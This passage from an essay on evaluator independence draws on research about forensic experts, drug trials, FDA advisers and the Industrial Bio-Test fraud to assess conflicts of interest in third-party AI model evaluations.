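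This tendency to favour the side that does the hiring is called adversarial allegiance. The effect was an average one, and individual scores varied far more than the averages did. In one case, according to RSOL Wisconsin, the prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's experts from about 17 to 34, so nobody could have told from a single score which side had hired the expert. The researchers looked for traits that would predict who was swayed and found none. The participants were no better at predicting this. Those who worked at state facilities thought private practitioners were more vulnerable, and experienced evaluators wrongly blamed inexperience. An organisation that relies on evaluators to say whether a tie has affected them will probably miss most of the bias.

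The lawyer also hinted at future work, so the experiment does not separate loyalty from the hope of being hired again. It does rule out the possibility that lawyers picked experts who already agreed with them.

That kind of selection may add to the bias in real cases. Short cites an earlier study by Murrie's team, which found that in 23 Texas trials the gap in psychopathy scores between the two sides' experts was 1.03 standard deviations, larger than in the experiment. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. None would work for the prosecution alone, but 18 would work for the defence and not the prosecution. On average, those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Similar selection could occur in AI evaluation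 if the people most critical of a developer refuse to work with it.

The gap between the two tools suggests that structured scoring leaves less room for bias, though bias may return when experts interpret the score. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts and found that how they reported and interpreted Static-99R scores depended on the side they usually worked for. AI evaluators face the same risk when they use a benchmark score to judge how dangerous a model is, even if a computer calculated the score.

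Not every experiment has found such a clear effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but the defence's experts emphasised evidence against it more than the victim's experts did. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no allegiance. Perhaps a written instruction has less influence than a conversation with a lawyer who might offer more work, but the experiments also had different participants, and many of the 159 were still students.

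Attempts to reduce the bias through training or instructions have had little success. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare rival explanations in a table, a method developed for intelligence analysts, but this did not significantly change their ratings or choice of evidence. Short gave some participants information about an expert witness's duties, which did not reduce allegiance either. That study had only 38 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

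A conflict of interest can distort experts' private opinions as well as the reports they write for whoever hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party influenced both what people stated publicly and what they judged privately. The bias persisted even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, and the researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on accountants, describes this process as moral seduction, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

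Incentives for accuracy therefore seem to have helped in Gujarat and failed in the laboratory, probably because a bonus can persuade an auditor to take a measurement and report it truthfully, but cannot correct an opinion he already believes is accurate. The repeat-business model, with its penalties and chances of detection, describes only deliberate leniency. Removing the tie before the work begins is a better way to address sincere bias, and this is a reason to keep developers from choosing their evaluators even when everyone involved is honest.

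Evaluators who design tests may also become attached to their own methods. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, one of them the Static-99.<br>

*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* found that risk assessment scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 in studies by the tools' own authors and at 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The scores therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in reoffending in the first group of studies and about 8% in the second. The gap remained after excluding the studies that had first validated each tool. This was not an experiment, and the tools' authors may have used their own tools more skilfully.

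People also seem to judge conflict-of-interest rules less fairly when the rules apply to them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found this bias among doctors and financial planners. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, still thought such professionals should help draft the rules for their own fields. The finding is a reason for AI evaluators to involve others when they write standards for their own independence, as they did with AEF-1.

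### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. Disclosure costs little and lets the expert keep working. Relying on it also means assuming that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice by roughly the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people receiving advice. In their experiment, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, partly because they expected listeners to discount their advice and partly because they seemed to feel that the warning made exaggerating morally acceptable. Listeners did not discount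 the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. In a hypothetical case, an adviser with an undisclosed conflict overstates a jar's value by $4 and the listener believes him, so the estimate is $4 too high. If disclosure leads the adviser to overstate the value by $8 and the listener subtracts only $3, the estimate is $5 too high.

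Later studies disagree about how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They doubt that these results would carry over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Their second point depends on clients wanting the truth, but Gujarat's auditors competed hard for clients who wanted a clean report.

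People usually see an AI evaluator's disclosure in a report, without meeting its author. An experiment with doctors comes closer to that situation. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. The doctors recognised good methods and trusted the better trials more. But when the summary disclosed drug company funding, they rated the methods as less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones.

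This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, a 2012 commentary in NEJM, defended the doctors, who do have a case. A summary of a large, well-run trial can leave out that the company chose a convenient comparison or left another trial unpublished. Readers who can't check for such choices have some reason to be wary of any trial the company paid for, however good it looks. So an evaluator who wants sound work to be believed has to publish enough for readers to check those choices.

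Participants in Kesselheim's study knew the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosures, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Other experiments have found that disclosures have little or no effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, average credibility was 4.64 with a statement of industry funding and 4.76 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The psychiatrists reacted much more to the result, rating summaries with negative findings 0.81 points more credible than those with positive ones. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

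Readers may therefore ignore a disclosure or discount good and bad work equally. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic, but readers had no way to work out how much to adjust the conclusion. Disclosure is still useful to someone who can act on it, such as a manager who can reassign the case.

### Applying the results to AI evaluation

None of these experiments tested AI evaluators, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. The findings on allegiance probably apply best to AI. Murrie's experts were experienced and recently trained, and they used established tools, yet a short conversation shifted their average scores. AI evaluators may work with a developer's staff for weeks, and borderline results require many judgements like those that left room for bias in the psychopathy scores.

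The fall in pollution is harder to reproduce because it depended on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity and sometimes did. A more honest AI evaluation will make a model safer only if the developer, a government or a customer responds to a bad result.

Random assignment also works less well in a small field. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. If only two organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a lottery will send each back to the same developer about half the time. Both will have reason to stay on good terms with every developer they might be assigned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators do. But longer assignments would also give evaluators more time to develop allegiance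 to the developer.

The small number of AI evaluators also limits research. Suppose researchers repeated Murrie's experiment with AI evaluators, each scoring one case. They would need about 33 evaluators on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, which is in the middle of the range for the psychopathy scores. For a shift of 0.3, closer to the Static-99R results, they would need about 175 on each side, and it could be hard to find that many qualified people. A smaller experiment could easily miss a shift of that size, so finding none would not show that evaluators were unbiased.

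Re-checks pose the most difficult problem. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology, so a large, repeated gap between their readings and the auditor's suggested that the auditor was at fault. A second team could likewise rerun an AI benchmark on the same version of a model, with the same settings, and catch an invented or selectively reported score. But the rerun would not show whether the first team had drawn out the model's full abilities, or whether the benchmark resembled the danger it was meant to test for. Two careful teams may disagree about both, and there is no accepted measurement to show which is right. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a re-check on these questions would reward them for using the checker's methods, even where those methods are mistaken.

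## Statistical studies of drug trials, advisers and reviewers

Experiments can show that a tie causes bias, but few involve real decisions with large sums at stake. Drug regulation has produced decades of records on real trials, votes and careers. Nobody assigned the money or the jobs at random, so these records are better evidence of a pattern's size than of its cause.

### How the FDA approves a drug

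In the United States, a company with a new drug asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. It then runs clinical trials, normally in three phases, to gather evidence that the drug is safe and works. Yang (2023), in *The FDA Revolving Door*, puts the average time from the first laboratory studies to approval at 12 years and the cost at more than $1 billion. The FDA sets the requirements but does not test the drug. Its staff review full reports of the company's studies and weigh the benefits against the risks, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians.

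For some drugs, the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions written by FDA staff. The FDA can disregard the votes, though the trade publication MedTech Dive reports that its decisions often match them. When they differ, the FDA is usually more cautious than the committee, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of earlier research.

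Like drug companies, AI developers run most of the tests on their own products, but AI lacks much of the rest of this system. An American developer can release a model without any agency's approval and need not hand over the results of every test it ran. No standing committee votes in public on whether its evidence is good enough. If money and career prospects still affect results in drug regulation, they could affect them more in AI, where nobody has to see the full evidence.

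### The funding effect

Trials that a company pays for favour its product more often than other trials do. Researchers call this a funding effect, and they have found it in studies of chemicals as well as drugs. The standard summary for medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues last updated it in 2017. The update covers 75 papers, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials they compare at more than 8,000.

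| Industry-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

The risk ratio is the share among industry-funded studies divided by the share among the rest. If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-funded ones did. The last row suggests that some of the difference arises after the data are collected, when authors decide what to write about them. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open reporting of trials, took the review to show that industry-funded studies also find fewer harms, but four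 papers with such a wide interval cannot establish that.

Lundh's team then checked whether industry-funded trials were of lower quality. Reviewers of medical evidence usually grade a trial on a standard list of weaknesses. They look at whether the researchers assigned patients at random and hid the assignments from the people enrolling them, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Industry-funded trials did about as well as others on most of these points and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment, which left the difference in results unexplained.

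This can happen because the standard list mostly covers how well researchers carried out a trial, not why they chose it. A company can randomise a trial perfectly and still compare its drug with a placebo when a good treatment already exists. It can also give a rival drug at a dose too low to work well, or so high that it causes side effects. It can measure cholesterol, which changes quickly, after three months instead of counting heart attacks.

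Choices like these are common. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the illness or death that patients care about. Ninety-five trials disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those described the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped with the writing.

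Part of the funding effect could arise without bias, because companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks good, while public bodies pay to settle real doubts. But this cannot explain the results of a 2006 review by Stephan Heres and colleagues of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-funded trials, the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine and risperidone each beat the other when its own maker was the sponsor. They cannot both be better for the same patients, so the design or the reporting of the trials must have made a difference. The researchers named doses and the choice of patients among the possible reasons.

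Cochrane's figures partly support the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment, who rated company-funded trials lower even when they were rigorous. A developer's report on its own model calls for similar caution, because the developer can choose an easy benchmark or put little effort into drawing out a dangerous ability without making a mistake that readers could find.

### Missing trials and advance registration

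Companies have also shaped the published record by leaving trials out of it. Outsiders can rarely count unpublished trials, but in 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues did so using FDA files. Companies had to register with the FDA every trial they meant to use to support an application, so the files included failed trials as well as successful ones. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the sample covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

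The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were conveyed a positive outcome, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. A doctor who read every journal would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) favourable, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

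A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the comparison to 105 trials and examined how failed trials were published as successes. In ten cases, the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Another five articles reported the main result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that the bias was smaller for newer antidepressants but still present.

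The main remedy is to register a trial before it starts. Researchers enter it in a public database and name its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. They then cannot quietly measure many outcomes and present the best one as the original aim, and outsiders can notice when researchers never report a trial's results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

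Another finding supports the idea that registration caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to pick their outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Still, Kaplan and Irvin accept that their before-and-after comparison cannot show cause. None of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference in results. They checked whether later trials had used tougher comparisons, but the share with a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%. They could not rule out that routine care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The Institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, after leaving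 most of the earlier ones to the researchers who proposed them.

Other comparisons give mixed support. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found registered trials just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. The paper suggests that companies may have registered their most promising trials first.

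Registration does not remove the funding effect either. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* covers only registered trials. Among the 83 with results, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55%) met their main aim, compared with 7 of 28 others (25%). A company that has to name its outcome in advance can still choose a weak comparator. Registering AI evaluations would probably have a similar limit, because a developer could register an easy test and report it faithfully.

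Industry contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later heart trials, yet nearly all of them found no benefit. Perhaps control over a trial's design matters more than the source of its money. The sample is far too small to prove this, but it would be good news for AI evaluators, who depend on developers for access.

### Advisers' ties and their votes

A doctor on an FDA advisory committee may own shares in the company whose drug is under review or have given paid talks for it. Two early studies found no significant link between such interests and votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. About half of the meetings included at least one person with a financial conflict, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts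 of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

Members with a financial interest only in the company applying for approval were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If a member with no ties has an even chance of voting for the company, a member with such an interest has a chance of about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, or a chance of about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16).

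Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties are associated with bias and that ties to several firms are not. The second result missed statistical significance, but that does not show that the effect is zero, however convenient this would be for AI evaluation, where the same few organisations work for several developers. A rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values suggests that the difference between 1.49 for exclusive ties and 1.16 for ties to several firms could easily be chance. The advisory board result is much stronger and is consistent with the experiments on forensic experts.

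Voting records don't show why advisers voted as they did. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug, and they would have voted for it without the fee. Some may also know the drug better than their colleagues do. Companies can also reward advisers after the vote, when no disclosure form will record it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count in which 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies.

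Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether financial conflicts affect how committee members vote. The evidence was consistent only for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying in the product's favour.

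The membership rules have recently changed, though perhaps not by much. In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, issued a directive to exclude employees of regulated companies from official membership wherever the law allows. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* points out that a 1997 law requires most of the industry members, and that they had no vote.

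The directive also promised patients and caregivers a larger role, but they often have ties of their own. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. (Kanter is the Pham-Kanter of the voting study.) At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding. At 11%, the group was funded by the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting, and even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded the group. The study did not test whether the ties changed votes.

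Advisers can also have an interest in a product because they promote it, as in a 2026 dispute at the FDA. The agency was considering looser restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In June, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported the committee's membership, and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In July the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). A rule about company employees does not necessarily cover people who promote a product in other ways.

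Such a directive also depends on who runs the agency. Makary resigned in May 2026, and RAPS reported in July that his acting successor had backtracked on some of his policies. By December the government had named another acting commissioner, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

### Reviewers who leave for industry

The FDA's own reviewers read the applications in detail, and many of them later work for the companies that submit such applications. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 reviewers who had worked on cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Mezher (2016) reports in *FDA and the Public Interest* that 27 were still at the agency. Of 26 who had left, 15 had gone to work or consult for the drug industry. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not find out what eight reviewers were doing.

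The study counted jobs and did not examine whether the reviewers who left had reviewed drugs any differently from their colleagues. It found no impropriety, as Grens notes in *Q&A*. Prasad worried that the prospect of an industry job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". He later joined the FDA as head of its vaccine division.

A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company might instead try to impress it by being thorough, because companies also want people who can spot the weaknesses in an application. Yang tested both ideas on 724 reviewers and 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers left for drug companies that had submitted applications in that period.

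The results depended on rank. Drugs reviewed by senior staff who later left went on to have more reports of harmful side effects, which Yang reads as a sign of leniency. Junior reviewers who later left spent longer on their reviews, which she reads as extra effort. Both patterns were stronger for companies near the leaver's later employer or old university, where the reviewer was presumably more likely to want a job. However, she found no evidence that leavers approved applications outright more often. Companies that hired people with more reviewing experience went on to produce drugs with fewer reported side effects.

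These measures are indirect. Reports of side effects depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are, and a long review may be slow rather than thorough. But the difference between ranks makes sense, since senior staff have more power to be lenient. In AI evaluation, the people who sign off on a report may therefore be a greater concern than the junior staff who run the tests. Disclosures of job discussions, such as METR's, would be more useful if they included the evaluator's role.

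For two years after leaving the European Medicines Agency, staff must report any new job to it. According to Mezher, the agency's director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there. Yang argues that a complete ban would block a useful flow of knowledge, and that the hope of a well-paid job later may be part of what attracts talented people to a public agency.

### Fees and deadlines

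Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they submit an application. The fee is due whether or not the agency approves the drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. But the agency depends on the industry more generally. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of the next one with the industry. Citing ProPublica, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that industry funded 27% of the FDA's scientific review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 1993 and 75% in 2017.

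In return for the money, the FDA promised faster decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Faster reviews helped patients if the drugs were good.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's concern for its reputation, asked whether the speed had drawbacks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn collected approval times for every new kind of drug molecule the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had up to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings. The comparison was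 with drugs approved earlier or after the deadline, according to *News Briefs*, a summary for clinicians. The painkiller Vioxx was among the drugs approved at the deadline.

The FDA disputed the finding, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The FDA identified errors in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged mistakes in a letter to the journal. He stood by his conclusion, however, and replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other could change the result a lot.

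The basic pattern reappeared in a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which found that approvals pile up just before deadlines and linked those approvals to more safety problems afterwards.

Haste may be the reason, but difficult applications also take longer, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier from the start. In the 2008 study, however, drugs that missed the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just in time. If difficulty were the only cause, the late drugs should have had the most problems. The result favours the explanation that reviewers cut their work short, though it isn't conclusive, because the late drugs also got more scrutiny.

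A legislature could adopt review deadlines without user fees, or the reverse. The distinction matters when user fees are treated as a model for funding AI evaluation, because AI evaluators already work under much tighter time limits than drug reviewers, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.1. If time pressure causes the pattern in drug approvals, paying AI evaluators from a neutral source would not prevent it.

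### Companies and regulators writing the tests together

Drug companies also help write the requirements that their products must meet. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, which became the International Council for Harmonisation in 2015. Experts from the regulators and the industry draft shared guidelines on how to test drugs, and the regulators then adopt and apply them in their own jurisdictions.

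The case for this arrangement is practical. If two countries require slightly different versions of the same study, a company has to run it twice, which uses more animals, exposes more volunteers to an experimental drug and delays treatment for patients. Regulators could agree on common rules alone, but company scientists run these tests every day and know which parts produce useful information.

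John Abraham and Tim Reed were much more critical in *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), a study of the council's work on toxicology in the 1990s. They argued that regulators and large companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify lower and looser standards of safety testing, and that the science did not support the claim that patients would be just as safe.

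The guideline on long-term toxicity tests shows how hard it is to judge such a charge. Dogs and other non-rodents had usually been dosed for 12 months in the United States, while European rules specified six. The council settled on nine, which weakened the American test and, on paper, strengthened the European one. Whether American patients lost anything depends on how often a drug causes damage that appears only in the last three months of a 12-month test, and on how serious that damage is. Toxicologists can investigate how often this happens, but deciding how much of this risk to accept for a faster and cheaper test is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

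By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence suggests capture but doesn't fully establish it. The companies openly wanted shorter tests and helped write the rules, so their intent is easier to establish than in most alleged cases of capture. Showing that the change went against the public interest is harder, because the public also benefits from fewer duplicate studies and earlier access to good drugs. Patients might have weighed those benefits against the risk differently, but the council's founding members were all regulators or industry associations.

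## Case histories from chemical safety testing

Chemical companies often hire contract laboratories to run animal tests on their products, and American regulators used to take these laboratories' reports largely on trust. In the 1970s, the regulators learned that the largest of these laboratories had been making up results.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, performed about 22,000 toxicology studies for companies and government agencies. By one estimate, it ran more than a third of all the toxicology tests in the country. In *Faking It* (1983), the journalist Keith Schneider drew on grand jury testimony to describe the lab's methods.

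Many of the studies were long-term feeding tests, in which rats or mice eat a chemical for up to two years and pathologists then compare their organs with those of untreated animals. At IBT, some of the animals lived in a room that technicians called the Swamp. A faulty watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist and flooded the floor, and in one two-year study 80% of the animals died. Bodies often rotted before anyone examined them, so nobody could tell whether the chemical had killed the animals. Technicians recorded these animals as "TBD/TDA", for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal".

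According to the testimony, IBT covered up such problems in several ways:

- In a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient that Monsanto sold for use in soap, a supervisor had staff replace dead rats with others from across the hall and told them not to record it.
- IBT stopped a 24-month study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn after 22 months. Philip Smith, the technician writing the report, found that nobody had done the final blood and urine tests, and he refused to sign. The finished report contained results for those tests, and his name.
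- Studies of two pesticides were supposed to include mice fed a known carcinogen. Toxicologists call such a group a positive control, because if its animals stay healthy, the experiment probably can't detect the harm it is meant to find. Too few of these mice survived, so a manager substituted figures from another client's study, in which staff had painted a carcinogen on the animals' skin.

Some clients were closely involved in IBT's studies. Paul Wright, a Monsanto toxicologist, joined IBT in 1971, supervised most of the TCC study, and returned to Monsanto after 18 months as its manager of toxicology. Prosecutors said he then wrote parts of the final report and pressed IBT's pathologist to withdraw a finding that TCC damaged rats' testicles. Documents from later lawsuits show a similar exchange in 1975 over PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. IBT's draft described one of them as "slightly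 tumorigenic", and IBT changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" at a Monsanto manager's request. A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that companies knew IBT "was the place to get the results they wanted", as the repeat-business model would predict.

But the funding model doesn't fully explain IBT's failures. Syntex, which made Naprosyn, complained about the quality of IBT's report and didn't know the study had ended early until the FDA told it in 1976. Government agencies also received poor work. During a study of irradiated beef for the Pentagon, one technician testified, staff hunting escaped mice with chloroform killed about 50 of the research animals, and the study continued. The Pentagon had no product to defend, so neutral funding alone would not have made IBT reliable. The laboratory had taken on more work than it could handle, and nobody outside was checking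 its records.

The fraud came to light in 1976, when an FDA investigator, Adrian Gross, read the Naprosyn study and thought the results looked unrealistic. He visited the laboratory and compared its reports with the raw data. The FDA then audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618 (71%). The EPA ran its own review of pesticide studies. In July 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* put the number of invalid tests at 801 and reported that the makers of 34 pesticides had 90 days to show that the products were safe or promise to do so. "Invalid" did not always mean fraudulent, since the EPA seems to have also used the label for studies that companies had chosen not to audit.

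That October a federal jury convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of mail fraud. The laboratory's founder, Joseph Calandra, had obtained a mistrial because he needed heart surgery.

Products with bad tests were not necessarily dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that other laboratories had since shown the four products in the criminal case to be safe. But Canada withdrew six pesticides whose makers chose not to repeat the studies. People had used these products for years without anyone knowing which were safe.

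### What Good Laboratory Practice checks

The main response was a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The FDA issued its version in December 1978, after inspections had found unreliable work at several laboratories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a common version in 1981, and its members agreed to accept test data from one another's laboratories if they followed it. The EPA (1983) issued its standards eleven days after the IBT convictions, having proposed them when it learned of the allegations.

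WHO's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001) describes rules that make one named person, the study director, responsible for the whole study. The director signs a written plan before the study starts, and any change to the plan needs a formal amendment. Staff follow written procedures, and the laboratory archives the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the study years later. A quality assurance team that takes no part in the study checks that these rules are followed. Results for Smith's missing blood tests would have been much harder to invent under these rules, because an inspector could have asked for the original readings.

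The rules do not cover the scientific design of a study, which WHO leaves to separate testing guidelines and to the regulator who reads the results. A laboratory can therefore comply fully while using a strain of rat that hardly responds to the chemical, or without ever examining the organ that the chemical damages.

The rules also don't prevent fraud unless somebody enforces them. In 1991, more than seven years after setting its standards, the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later found that between 2009 and 2013 the EPA inspected only 51 to 80 laboratories a year, out of about 1,400 that did pesticide studies. At that rate, it would inspect the average laboratory once every 17 to 27 years.

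### Bisphenol A and the choice of studies

Regulators came to treat compliance with GLP as a reason to trust a study's conclusions as well as its records. This caused a long dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts get into food, and BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. Everyone agreed that large doses harmed laboratory animals, but they disagreed about doses close to those that people receive.

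In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 (90%) reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, which is far wider than the funding effect in drug trials. But the two groups of studies also differed in design. Industry mostly paid for large studies that followed official guidelines, while many public grants went to smaller studies looking for new kinds of harm.

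A review from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis judged the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A very weak. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) replied that the American Plastics Council had funded the review and that it covered only 19 of the many available studies.

The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relied mainly on a few industry-funded Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) studies when they declared bisphenol A (BPA) safe at current exposures. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) argued that this confused careful record-keeping with good science. It pointed out that publicly funded studies have to pass expert review to get funding and again to be published, and that rival laboratories then try to repeat the results.

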